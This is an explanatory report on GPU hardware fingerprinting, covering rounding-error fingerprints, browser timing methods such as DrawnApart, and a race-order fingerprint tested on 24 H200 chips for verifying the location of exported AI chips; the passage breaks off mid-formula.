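Clifford and colleagues list results for 17 GPU models with various versions of PyTorch, a framework for AI programs, and CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The 38 combinations gave 27 different fingerprints. The first four characters of some of them were:

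| GPU | PyTorch 1.13, CUDA 11.7 | PyTorch 2.2.0, CUDA 12.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A40 | 5bcb | 6808 |
| RTX A6000 | 5bcb | 6808 |
| RTX 3090 Ti | 5bcb | 6808 |
| L40S | 5d5b | bb51 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | 5d5b | bb51 |
| RTX A4000 | 3979 | ef21 |
| RTX 4000 Ada | 3979 | 4141 |
| H100 NVL | 834a | 8399 |

The paper reports that different GPUs of the same model had the same fingerprint if the framework version was the same, but it doesn't report how many GPUs of each model it compared. This is the most direct evidence that a numerical fingerprint cannot identify an individual chip. It also contradicts the paper's claim that these fingerprints can lock an AI model to "specific individual devices".

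Several GPU models also share a fingerprint, probably because the library divides the work according to the number of SMs. The A40, RTX A6000 and RTX 3090 Ti share one, and all have 84 SMs by NVIDIA's specifications. The RTX 3090 uses the same chip design but has 82 SMs, and it had its own fingerprint. The RTX A4000 and RTX 4000 Ada belong to different generations but both have 48 SMs, and they matched under the older software, which probably had no kernels for the newer chip. If the number of SMs does explain these matches, the H100 SXM5 and the H200 may well match too, since they are of the same generation and both have 132 SMs.

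The hash is 256 bits long but contains far less information. With PyTorch 2.2.0, 16 GPU models produced 13 fingerprints, which is at most 3.7 bits, so the hash makes a poor encryption key. Trying one key on the researchers' small test network took 0.3 seconds of processor time with the simplest form of encryption, so an attacker could try all 27 fingerprints in about 8 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that none of their locks provides security on its own.

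Another test counted the clock cycles a GPU needs for a series of additions. The RTX 2080 Ti and RTX 8000 both took 301,657 cycles, and the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 both took 309,338. Counting cycles instead of seconds removes the effect of clock frequency, the largest difference between chips of the same model. The program also keeps only the fastest of 2,048 measurements, which discards most of the remaining variation.

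### Masking memory with the fingerprint

Monfared and colleagues adapted this fingerprint to stop a prover from handing its work to an unapproved type of GPU. The GPU passes a fixed input through a sequence of layers in several batch sizes and collects the deviations in an error vector *E*. It hashes the vector to get a key:

*R* = BLAKE2b(*E*)

The key generates a pseudo-random mask for a large block of random data in the GPU's memory. For each part *j* of the block,

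masked data *j* = data *j* ⊕ mask *j*

where ⊕ flips every bit of the data for which the mask has a 1. Masking 1011 with 0110, for example, gives 1101. The masked block then takes the place of the original in a test of whether the data have stayed in the GPU's own memory.

If a single bit of *E* differs, the hash produces an unrelated key and a completely different mask, so a GPU with different rounding errors should fail. But the scheme can't tolerate any noise, so a genuine GPU that returned several different results, like the P100 above, would often fail too.

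Monfared and colleagues concede that the deviations "do not distinguish individual GPUs", but say that they uniquely characterise a GPU model. They cite Clifford and colleagues in support, but Clifford and colleagues' results show that the deviations do not uniquely characterise the A40, RTX A6000 or RTX 3090 Ti.

The fixed input is a bigger weakness because it makes *R* the same every time. A prover could compute *R* once on a genuine H100, store it, and use it to mask data on any other GPU. The masking requires a pass through the whole block, but the prover doesn't have to repeat the calculation that is supposed to reveal the hardware. A fresh random input for each test would fix this, but the verifier would then have to know the right rounding errors for every new input, for instance by running the same software on a GPU of the same model.

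### Why identical chips agree

Manufacturing differences make some chips slower than others, but they don't change the result of an addition as long as the signals settle before the next clock tick. Manufacturers leave a safety margin to ensure this, so healthy chips of the same model carry out the same operations and round in the same places.

Chips of the same model can also have different SMs switched off, since the 12 that an H100 SXM5 leaves unused need not be the same on every chip. If the program combines partial results in a fixed order, the final result is the same whichever SMs computed them. Alpay and Başaran's two workstation cards returned identical bits when the order was fixed, which gives this limited support.

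Many programs don't fix the order of additions. Their threads add partial sums to a shared total as soon as they finish, which is often faster than waiting. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) treats this as equivalent to shuffling the terms at random before adding them. Suppose three threads contribute 2,048, 1 and 1 to a total in FP16. The total is 2,050 if the 2,048 arrives last and 2,048 otherwise. If all six orders are equally likely, one run in three gives 2,050, on any chip.

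This run-to-run variation does not by itself identify a chip. Two chips that run such a program will usually produce different results, but so will two runs on the same chip. The variation could reveal an individual chip only if that chip's threads tended to finish in a characteristic order, which would be a difference in timing rather than arithmetic.

### Software updates and software copies

Clifford and colleagues tested 16 GPU models with both PyTorch 1.13 and 2.2.0, and every model's fingerprint differed between the two versions. The RTX A6000 had three fingerprints across seven software combinations. Some updates make no difference. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the CUDA version on an RTX 8000, the outputs of their image-recognition network stayed identical. The verifier still has to test each new version, but it needs only one reference machine per GPU model to do so.

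If a fingerprint depends on software, a prover can also change it deliberately. For example, a program on one GPU can add numbers in the order another GPU would use. The internal additions of tensor cores are harder to copy because they are built into the circuits, but researchers have reproduced them in software. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* presents a toolbox that covers the A100, L40S, H100, H200 and B200, among others, and checks it against the hardware with large numbers of random inputs. For 64-bit numbers, these tensor cores behave like a chain of standard fused multiply-adds, so no special model is necessary. The corresponding work on AMD covers three generations.

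Getting such a model exactly right takes care. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025), which models three earlier NVIDIA generations, corrects a previous claim that tensor cores always round towards zero. But once someone has accurately modelled a chip design, anyone can use the model to reproduce the design's fingerprint on an ordinary processor.

The remaining obstacle to emulation is speed. An emulator that performs 100 million multiply-adds per second would need a little over four minutes to do the 25.5 billion required for a single copy of the input in Clifford and colleagues' test. Because the input never changes, the prover has to do this only once. The same emulator would take about four days to multiply two fresh random matrices of 32,768 rows and columns, which an H100 does in 70 milliseconds. A deadline would therefore rule out this emulator, but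 it might not rule out a faster one, particularly one running on a GPU. Nobody has established how fast the best possible emulator would be.

Emulators could also help the verifier. Once the prover has committed to a product of that size, the verifier could pick 1,000 entries at random and emulate only those. This takes 33 million multiply-adds, or a third of a second at the speed assumed above, and doesn't require a GPU of the same model. The prover has to get every entry right to the last bit before the deadline, so passing could be quite good evidence that the chip has the stated tensor cores, though any other chip with the same tensor cores would pass too.

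Some marketplaces want to remove the numerical differences between GPU models. Gensyn, which is building a network for AI computation on machines whose owners don't trust each other, has developed "reproducible operators", versions of common AI operations that fix the order of floating-point calculations so that different GPU models return the same bits. One machine can then check another's work by comparing hashes, which Boniardi and colleagues considered impossible across a marketplace's GPUs. A provider who used these operators would also erase the fingerprint.

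### Chips that make mistakes

If healthy chips produce the same results because their circuits finish in time, a chip might be identifiable when its circuits don't. G-PUF, which Forlin, Husemann and colleagues proposed in 2020, builds a physically unclonable function from the errors a GPU makes when it runs outside its normal limits.

Suppose the slowest path through a multiplier takes 95% of a clock cycle on one chip and 97% on another. Raising the clock frequency by 4% shortens the cycle to about 96% of its previous length. The second chip then makes errors, while the first still computes correctly. A GPU has thousands of multipliers, each with its own small delays, so the pattern of errors could be different on every chip.

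Such a pattern is hard to reproduce. In the same example, if the first chip warms up and its circuits slow by 2%, its slowest path takes 96.9% of the original cycle, and the chip begins to make errors too. The verifier would have to know the temperature, voltage and clock frequency, all of which the operator controls. This was one reason Ivanov and colleagues rejected GPU-based PUFs for SAGE. An operator would also be reluctant to push a GPU into making errors while it is running a customer's work. And after mapping a chip's errors, the operator could insert them into correct products computed on any other machine.

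Clifford and colleagues mention G-PUF as a possible source of keys but did not test it. They favor the contents of a GPU's shared memory at start-up, which an earlier study had found to differ between chips. They say these contents hold more than 256 bits of information and estimate the error rate at 5%, so using them would require error correction. However, the contents do not come from arithmetic, and reading them again requires restarting the GPU.

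Defective chips can also make errors under normal conditions. If one multiplier always gets a certain bit wrong, the chip will return the same wrong product whenever that multiplier handles the same numbers, and other chips of its model will not. A verifier who recorded the fault could recognise the chip later. But this can't distinguish all the chips in a fleet, because most have no such fault. The fault might also come and go with temperature, and the program might assign the affected calculation to a different SM next time. An operator who noticed the fault would probably replace the chip, and one who wanted to impersonate the chip would only have to change the same bit in a correct product.

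## DrawnApart and the first separation of identical GPUs through a browser

Healthy GPUs of the same model compute the same results, but the processing blocks inside them may take slightly different amounts of time. Research on web tracking gave the first good evidence that ordinary software can use these differences to tell identical GPUs apart. Websites have long used cookies, small files stored by the browser, to recognise returning visitors. As browsers restricted cookies, some sites turned to browser fingerprinting, in which a script on the page collects details such as the browser version, screen size and list of fonts. Two computers with the same hardware and software have the same details, so a tracker can't use them to tell the computers apart.

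### Counting frames in 2015

Nakibly, Shelef and Yudilevich (2015), in *Hardware Fingerprinting Using HTML5*, tried timing the graphics hardware instead. Their web page drew three increasingly complex 3D scenes and counted the frames that appeared in each five-second interval. Across 130 computers, the count for the most complex scene carried 5.14 bits of information. Much of this probably came from differences between GPU models.

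The researchers also tested nine desktops with the same NVIDIA Quadro 600 card and the same software. The frame counts were 177, 182, 190, 195, 200, 232, 234, 236 and 249, and each computer's count was consistent when they repeated the test. They had hoped to measure clock skew, which is usually measured in parts per million, but the fastest computer drew 41% more frames than the slowest. They concluded that GPUs of the same model must also differ in other ways.

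The frame count can't show what those factors are, because it depends on the browser and the graphics driver as well as the GPU. It is also a single number, and repeated counts on one computer could differ by about five frames, so the computers that scored 232, 234 and 236 would be hard to tell apart.

### Slowing down one unit at a time

*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that compares a GPU's execution units with each other instead of measuring the speed of the whole GPU. Execution units correspond roughly to NVIDIA's SMs. The system, DrawnApart, runs on a web page without special permissions and uses WebGL, the standard interface through which web pages draw 3D graphics.

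The page has the GPU draw several points at once, and the GPU runs a short program to calculate each point's position. The graphics software seems to assign points to execution units in the same order every time, so the page can select a unit by choosing a point, without identifying the unit.

For most points, the program immediately returns a fixed position. For the chosen point, it first runs a slow "stall function", which repeats an operation such as multiplication many times. The drawing is complete only when the last unit has finished, so the time for one pass is roughly

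*T*(*S*) ≈ *t*₀ + the largest *t*ᵢ among the units *i* in *S*

where *S* is the set of units running the stall function, *t*ᵢ is the time that unit *i* takes to run it, and *t*₀ is a fixed overhead. If three units need 20.0, 20.3 and 20.1 milliseconds, stalling each in turn gives three passes that differ by up to 0.3 milliseconds. The page repeats this for every point and records the times in a list, called a trace. In one example, a trace had 176 measurements, 11 for each of 16 points.

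A second version stalls every combination of points, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 passes for ten points. The ten passes with a single stalled point would predict all the others if the formula above were exact, but units can also slow each other down, for instance when several need the few circuits that calculate trigonometric functions. Laor and colleagues suspect these conflicts help to distinguish GPUs.

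DrawnApart timed the passes in three ways. The "onscreen" method waits for the browser to refresh the display, so each pass must last at least 16 milliseconds. The "offscreen" method draws to a hidden image and allows shorter passes. The third method reads a timer on the GPU, which not all hardware supports.

### Results on identical machines

The laboratory tests covered 88 devices in nine sets. The desktops in each set came from a single order, had the same system software and stood in the same temperature-controlled room. Laor and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled traces from every device in a set, then used it to identify which device had produced a new trace. The table gives the best result for each set.

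| Devices | GPU | Number | Chance | Accuracy | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel i5-3470 desktops | Intel HD 2500 | 10 | 10.0% | 93.0% | Onscreen |
| Intel i5-4590 desktops | Intel HD 4600 | 23 | 4.3% | 63.7% | Offscreen |
| Intel i5-8500 desktops | Intel UHD 630 | 15 | 6.7% | 55.5% | Offscreen |
| Intel i5-10500 desktops | NVIDIA GTX 1650 | 10 | 10.0% | 95.8% | GPU timer |
| Apple Mac mini | Apple M1 | 4 | 25.0% | 73.1% | GPU timer |
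| Samsung Galaxy S8 series | Mali-G71 | 6 | 16.7% | 36.7% | Onscreen |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 series | Mali-G72 | 6 | 16.7% | 54.3% | Onscreen |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 series | Mali-G76 | 8 | 12.5% | 54.1% | Onscreen |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 series | Mali-G77 | 6 | 16.7% | 92.7% | Onscreen |

Every result is well above chance. Two existing fingerprinting services gave all ten GTX 1650 machines the same fingerprint. However, the method needs tuning for each GPU model. On the i5-3470 desktops, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 36.3% with offscreen timing, and on the i5-4590 desktops it was only 15.2% with the GPU timer. The S10 set mixed the S10e, S10 and S10+, which may have made those phones easier to tell apart.

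The ten GTX 1650s are the only separate graphics cards in the table and the closest to a data-centre GPU. Even perfect accuracy among ten cards would have provided only 3.3 bits of information. The test also used only computers that the classifier had trained on.

### Does the signal come from the GPU?

Laor and colleagues tested which part of the computer the classifier recognised by swapping the hard drives of two of the i5-3470 desktops. The classifier still identified both computers correctly, so it was not relying on the installed software. They then put the drives back and swapped the processors, and the classifier identified each computer as the one its processor had come from.

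This is good evidence that the signal comes from the chip, though the test covered only two computers. It doesn't isolate the GPU, because in these machines the GPU and the main processor are on the same chip. Swapping two GTX 1650 cards would have been a better test, but DrawnApart reports no such swap. The GTX 1650 results offer some support for the GPU as the source, because accuracy rose from 70.0% to 95.8% when the GPU kept the time instead of the main processor.

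Restarting the computers caused more trouble. A classifier trained on the i5-3470 desktops before a restart was right only 50.3% of the time afterwards. Some computers kept their fingerprints, but others had fingerprints that changed considerably with each restart. A manufacturing difference would survive a restart, so at least on the computers whose fingerprints changed, much of the signal must depend on something the system sets when it starts up.

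Accuracy also depends on the browser version. A classifier trained on Chrome 80 was about 90% accurate on other releases of version 80 but only about 60% accurate on version 81. Training on both versions restored accuracy to around 90%. A verifier could do the same, but would have to enrol each chip again after a major update.

Temperatures between 26.4 and 37 °C had no effect, but Laor and colleagues can't rule out effects outside that range, and they did not control the GPU's voltage. They also did not test load separately, as the laboratory computers were otherwise idle. In a 24-day test on 21 of the i5-4590 desktops, with a browser restart in every cycle, accuracy stayed above chance but was lower than in the main experiment. With Chrome, it also declined slightly over time.

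Nobody has established what physically causes the timing differences. Execution units that share a clock should take the same number of clock cycles for the same work, so it isn't obvious why slightly slower transistors would affect the timing. WebGL experts who reviewed the work suggested differences in power consumption or in how chips respond to heat. Laor and colleagues say only manufacturers have the information to check either idea.

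### The crowd-sourced study

To test DrawnApart outside the laboratory, Laor and colleagues added it to a browser extension whose users had volunteered for fingerprinting research. Over seven months in 2021, they collected 370,392 fingerprints from 2,550 devices. Every four hours, the extension recorded seven traces of 1,024 passes each; recording all seven took about 12 seconds. The researchers trained a neural network to turn each trace into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for traces from the same device. They could then add a new device without retraining the network.

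Given one earlier recording of each device, the system picked the right device 5.44% of the time. With ten recordings, accuracy rose to 9.22%, compared with 0.05% for random guessing. The devices had many different GPU models, which makes the task easier than separating identical chips. But over 90% of them shared their reported GPU description with at least one other device, and the largest group with the same description had 534 devices.

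A weak signal is still useful to a tracker when combined with others. Laor and colleagues added DrawnApart to FP-Stalker, an existing program that follows a browser as its fingerprint changes. With weekly visits to a site, the median tracking time rose from 17.5 to 28 days. The largest gain was 67%, from 18 to 30 days, with visits every six days.

### Racing for a lock

The 2022 paper also describes a faster prototype that uses Chrome's experimental support for general computation on the GPU. Many threads simultaneously try to acquire a lock that only one can hold at a time, and the page records the order in which they get it. On the ten i5-3470 desktops, this method was 98% accurate and took 150 milliseconds, compared with eight seconds for the onscreen method.

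Laor and Oren's *LockedApart* turned the idea into an attack using WebGPU, a newer interface that lets web pages run general computations on the GPU. Each thread that gets the lock increases a shared counter and records its position. If four threads get the lock in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the trace is 2, 4, 1, 3, because thread 1 came second, thread 2 fourth, thread 3 first and thread 4 third. A classifier learns which orders are typical of each device. The page needs neither graphics nor a timer.

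They compared this with DrawnApart on six identical GTX 1650 machines and four Galaxy S23 phones:

| Devices | Browser | Speed relative to DrawnApart | Accuracy relative to DrawnApart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 GTX 1650 machines | Chrome | 16 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 GTX 1650 machines | Brave | 16 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 Galaxy S23 phones | Chrome | 310 times | 1.8 times |

On the phones, DrawnApart took about 16 seconds per trace, while LockedApart took about 50 milliseconds. The gain in accuracy there is less certain, because Laor and Oren collected only 62 DrawnApart traces on the phones, compared with 750 for LockedApart. Their chart of accuracies ends at 60%, well below the 95.8% that DrawnApart reached on ten GTX 1650 machines in 2022, and there is no sign that accuracy on the GTX 1650 has improved since then. Laor and Oren call their results preliminary.

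Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) ran a much larger test in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*. Their method, AtomicIncrement, also uses WebGPU and is based on how the GPU schedules its threads. It recognised a device from a pool of 500 with 70% accuracy, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. They report that the method takes little computation and that its accuracy remained stable under various conditions across more than two million fingerprints. If the 500 devices had a typical mix of GPU models, part of that accuracy comes from recognising the model, so the result can't be compared directly with tests on identical machines.

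### Tracking and attestation

A website that tracks its visitors can usually assume that they aren't pretending to have someone else's GPU. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in the 2026 extended version of *DrawnApart*. A verifier who wants attestation can't make the same assumption, because the operator controls the browser, the driver and the operating system, and may have a good reason to pass one chip off as another.

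Such an operator could easily deceive DrawnApart. A trace is just a list of times that the script sends to the server, so he could replay old traces from the genuine chip. A little added noise would look natural, because real traces also vary.

The verifier could measure the times itself, but varying network delays would make the measurements less precise. A pass in the crowd-sourced study took about 1.6 milliseconds. When Laor and colleagues simulated a less precise timer on the i5-4590 desktops, random errors of up to 0.3 milliseconds reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 37.6%. Delays across the internet often vary by more than 0.3 milliseconds.

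The extended version considers one kind of deception, in which a thief has stolen a user's password and browser fingerprint and imitates the user's browser to avoid being asked for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by phone. The website compares the thief's DrawnApart trace with the average for the GPU description that the thief's browser reports. At a setting that caught 99% of the simulated attempts, 19.4% of honest visits passed without a second proof, and at one that caught 99.9%, only 9.0% did.

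This checks the GPU's model and software, not the individual chip. Laor and colleagues write that even attackers with identical hardware "cannot reliably evade detection", but in their simulated attempts the attacker's GPU description always differed from the one he claimed. An attacker with the same GPU model and software would probably be about as likely to pass as an honest user. The error rates would also be too high for monitoring chips. A website can ask for a code from the 80.6% of honest visitors who don't pass, but a regulator can't treat four out of five honest operators as suspects.

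To prevent replay, Laor and colleagues propose changing the stall function for every test. With sequences of up to five operations chosen from ten, there are

10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ = 111,110

possible challenges. Recording them all at one per second would take about 31 hours. That might stop a phishing site, but not an operator who has had the chip for months. Allowing ten operations would increase the recording time to about 350 years, but the operator might not need to record everything. If a few hundred traces revealed the relative speeds of the units, he could perhaps calculate the rest. Laor and colleagues have not tested this. Their spoofing experiments all used the same stall function, and they acknowledge that an attacker could replay a trace.

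The underlying measurement could still be useful for attestation. DrawnApart shows that software without special access can find differences between GPUs of the same model, and that a race can reveal them in a fraction of a second. Comparing units within a chip also has an advantage over measuring the chip's overall speed. An operator can imitate a slower chip's overall speed by lowering the clock frequency of a faster one, but this should leave the units' relative speeds unchanged. A verifier can also ask for more than a website can, such as a particular driver version, a longer test or a program that runs outside the browser.

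The reported accuracies are a poor guide to how well the method would work in a data centre. The laboratory tests used desktops and phones in sets of at most 23, and the effect of restarts suggests that some of what the classifier learned was not a permanent property of the chip. Success at tracking also does not show that a fingerprint is hard to forge. Tee and Happel's adaptation of the WebGPU work for the H200 uses seeds that are meant to address this problem.

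## Race-order fingerprints on 24 H200 chips

Tee and Happel want to use fingerprints to catch an operator who buys AI chips for a data centre in one country and secretly moves them to another. They tested their method on 24 rented H200s. NVIDIA needs US permission to sell H200s to China.

### Locating a chip by its response time

In a delay-based location check, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Each millisecond of round trip allows for at most 100 km of optical fibre between the server and the chip. If the reply takes 12 milliseconds, the chip is within a circle of radius 1,200 km around the server. A server in another city gives a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap.

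An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The check therefore works best with a server near the data centre where the chip is supposed to be. Even then it overestimates the distance, because cables take detours and routers add delays.

All of this locates only the machine that replied. If the operator ships the H200 abroad and leaves a cheap computer in its place, that computer can reply just as quickly. In a March 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that smugglers similarly set up replica servers to deceive human inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

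The 2024 proposal by Brass and Aarne therefore also requires evidence of which chip replied. Existing schemes rely on a key stored in the chip for this evidence. Tee and Happel, who build on the proposal, use a fingerprint instead because the operator might extract the key.

### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking for exported AI chips. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on the chips it covers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42 to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). The Congressional Budget Office estimates that implementing it would cost $12 million through 2031 (*H.R.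 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

The committee's version is less strict about both the deadline and the method. It gives the Secretary a year to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted (as quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Location checks by response time would qualify, as would periodic audits at the customer's site.

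Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. The defence bill had not yet passed, and its final text was not public. Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the bill still allows a choice of methods.

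The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, publicly called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could comply, though never in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays his account, which NVIDIA has not confirmed. Infobae also reports that *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, found that response-time checks were the cheapest option.

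### NVIDIA's own location software

NVIDIA already has software that can estimate where its GPUs are. It announced the product, now named Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring GPU health, and stressed that the GPUs contain no tracking hardware. A program that customers install on their servers sends data on usage, temperature and errors to NVIDIA's cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that NVIDIA's tracking software estimates location from such data and from network delays.

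In November 2026, according to Bloomberg's sources, NVIDIA began requiring Southeast Asian cloud providers to use the service if they want to become official partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would extend the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes NVIDIA as saying that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products" for government audits. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date and did not explain how it would check locations in those audits.

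Fleet Intelligence confirms a chip's identity with vendor-key attestation, but NVIDIA offers this part of the service only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H200, from the older Hopper generation, can produce a signed attestation report, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't request one. The service has to rely on what the operator's own server reports about the chip, so a fingerprint might help confirm its identity.

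### A race between 132 SMs

Tee and Happel's method extends AtomicIncrement, the WebGPU fingerprint by Hohentanner and colleagues. The GPU keeps a counter in its memory, starting at zero. In each round, one thread on each of the H200's 132 SMs waits briefly, then adds one to the counter. The addition is "atomic", meaning the GPU reads the old value and writes the new one in an indivisible step, so no two threads can read the same value. The value a thread reads is the number of additions made before its own.

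Each SM stores the values its threads read, round after round. The fingerprint consists of the stored values of all SMs, joined into one long list. To compare two fingerprints *p* and *q*, Tee and Happel add up the differences between corresponding entries:

distance = |*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + |*p*₃ − *q*₃| + …

Suppose a chip with four SMs produces 0, 2, 1, 3 in one run and 0, 3, 1, 2 in the next, because two SMs have swapped places. The distance between the two runs is 2. If a second chip produces 2, 0, 3, 1, its distance from the first run is 8.

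The verifier controls the race with a seed, which a pseudo-random generator expands into a long series of numbers. These numbers determine which thread on each SM takes part and how long it waits, and both change from round to round. A new seed changes which SMs have a head start.

The program also warms up the GPU before the first round and makes all SMs wait for each other at regular intervals. Tee and Happel arrived at this design by trial and error, since NVIDIA publishes little about the H200's internals. They do not explain why the order differs between chips. A plausible reason is that some SMs have a longer path to the counter than others, and that these lengths vary slightly from chip to chip.

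### Enrolment, and keeping the seeds secret

Before a chip is sold, someone the verifier trusts runs the program on it with many random seeds and records the fingerprints. After the sale, the verifier sends one of these seeds at each check, compares the reply with the record and doesn't use that seed again.

The operator must not be able to predict the seeds, or he could record the chip's answers before shipping it abroad. If there are enough possible seeds, recording answers for all of them would take too long. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds, and at 2.9 seconds each, the chip would need 395 years. More GPUs wouldn't help, because only the chip in question can produce its own fingerprints.

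But the verifier can use only the short list of seeds it has enrolled. If a list of 1,000 seeds leaks to the operator, even without the fingerprints, he can record the answer to every future challenge in 48 minutes with the chip. A manufacturer would therefore have to protect the list about as carefully as its secret keys, and use a different list for each chip so that one leak doesn't expose the whole fleet.

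Enrolment also takes time. In their main test, Tee and Happel recorded eight runs per seed. At that rate, enrolling one chip with 1,000 seeds takes

1,000 × 8 × 2.9 s = 23,200 s ≈ 6.4 hours

A thousand seeds last less than three years if the verifier checks the chip once a day. Enrolling a million chips would take 6.4 million GPU-hours, or about nine months at a factory that could enrol 1,000 chips at a time. This is a serious cost for a manufacturer that could otherwise sell the chips straight away, though probably not a prohibitive one for products this expensive.

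The verifier could reduce the work at the factory by enrolling fewer seeds there and adding more later. Whenever a chip passed a check, the verifier would send it some new seeds and record the answers. But an impostor who passed once could then supply the records for all later checks.

### 480 runs on rented chips

Tee and Happel rented the 24 H200s through vast.ai, a marketplace for GPU time. They used two seeds and ran the program ten times per chip and seed, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Two runs on the same chip usually gave similar fingerprints, while fingerprints from different chips were usually much farther apart. Occasionally a chip produced a fingerprint quite unlike its others.

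For each chip and seed, they used two of the ten runs as simulated later checks and the other eight as the enrolment record. They compared each test run with all 192 enrolled runs for that seed and attributed it to the chip that produced the closest one. They combined the results over the possible ways of dividing the runs.

| Procedure | Correctly identified | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run per check | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
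| Two runs per check, using the better match | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

A single run therefore identified the wrong chip about once in 80 attempts. Using two runs removes these errors because one good run is enough. Unlike DrawnApart, this method required no machine learning.

The intervals are about as wide as they would be for 480 independent runs and 240 independent pairs, but the runs are not independent because twenty come from each chip. If another H200 closely resembled a chip in the set, all of its runs might fail together. The intervals therefore describe how reliably the method recognises these 24 chips, and are a much weaker guide to how reliably it would recognise others.

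The division into enrolment and checking is also artificial. Because Tee and Happel shuffled the ten runs, some of the "later" checks came before some of the enrolment runs. The test shows that fingerprints repeat within one set of measurements, but a real check might come two years after enrolment, with the chip in a different server.

### Recognising a chip that was never enrolled

Picking the nearest match from a closed set is easier than deciding whether a chip is the right one. Suppose a noisy run on chip 7 is at a distance of 60 from its own record and 70 from the nearest record of any other chip. The nearest match is still correct, but a verifier that had to accept or reject the claim "this is chip 7" would need a fixed distance limit. A limit of 50 would reject the genuine chip, and a limit of 65 would accept it but would also accept an unknown chip at a distance of 62.

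Tee and Happel do not report how often such a limit would fail. Their plot of distances shows good separation between chips, but also an occasional large distance within a chip, which makes a limit hard to set. The two-run procedure would help genuine chips here, but it would also give an impostor two attempts. If an impostor had a 0.5% chance of succeeding on one attempt, it would have about a 1% chance over two independent attempts.

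Each fingerprint is a long list of numbers, so it may well contain more than the 4.6 bits needed to tell 24 chips apart, but a test with 24 chips can't show that. Such a test covers only 276 pairs of chips. Even if none of those pairs could be confused, and even if the pairs were independent trials, the results would still be compatible with about 1% of all pairs being too similar to separate. At that rate, each chip in a fleet of a million would be indistinguishable from about 10,000 others. An operator with 300 spare H200s could expect to find about three that pass for the one he wants to hide.

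Testing a few hundred chips would provide much more evidence on this, and it would take only about a minute per chip with two seeds and ten runs.

### How far a chip can move in 29 milliseconds

A computation that takes 2.9 seconds can easily hide the delay from relaying a challenge to a chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel do not report how much the running time varied. If it varied by 1%, the verifier would have to tolerate about 29 milliseconds of variation, which is enough for a round trip to a place 2,900 km away, farther than the roughly 2,600 km from Singapore to Shenzhen.

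| Time hidden or saved | In milliseconds | Distance it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% of the run | 2.9 | 290 km |
| 1% | 29 | 2,900 km |
| 5% | 145 | 14,500 km |
| 7% | 203 | Anywhere on Earth |

Random variation is the easier half of the problem because it averages out. Over 100 checks, variation of 1% shrinks to about 0.1%, while a detour adds the same delay every time. With those checks, the verifier could narrow the distance to about 290 km in under five minutes of computing. The checks would use up 100 seeds, a tenth of the list above, because the operator could replay his first answer if the verifier sent the same seed again.

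Averaging doesn't protect against an operator who makes the program run faster. For example, the program in Tee and Happel's published outline starts with a warm-up that doesn't depend on the seed, so an operator could keep the chip warm all day and skip that step. The verifier could prevent this by sending the seed only after the warm-up, but it would also have to look for every other part of the program that the operator could shorten or do in advance.

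A shorter race would help with both problems. With a tenth of the rounds, the run might take 0.29 seconds, and a 1% variation in that time would hide only 290 km. But the fingerprint would contain a tenth as many numbers, so noise would affect it more. Tee and Happel do not report how accuracy changes with the number of rounds.

### Predicting the order of arrival

The scheme works only if nobody can produce a chip's fingerprint in time without live access to that chip. This must hold even if the adversary has the program, the seed, other H200s and a large collection of answers that the chip gave before he moved it.

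Research on earlier PUFs gives reason to doubt that a large number of possible challenges is enough. The best-known example is the arbiter PUF, in which two signals race through a chain of, say, 64 stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge decides whether the signals continue straight ahead or switch paths, and the response is 0 or 1 depending on which signal arrives first. There are 2^64 challenges, far too many to record. But the difference between the two arrival times is just a sum of small delays,

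Δ = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*₆₅*φ*₆₅

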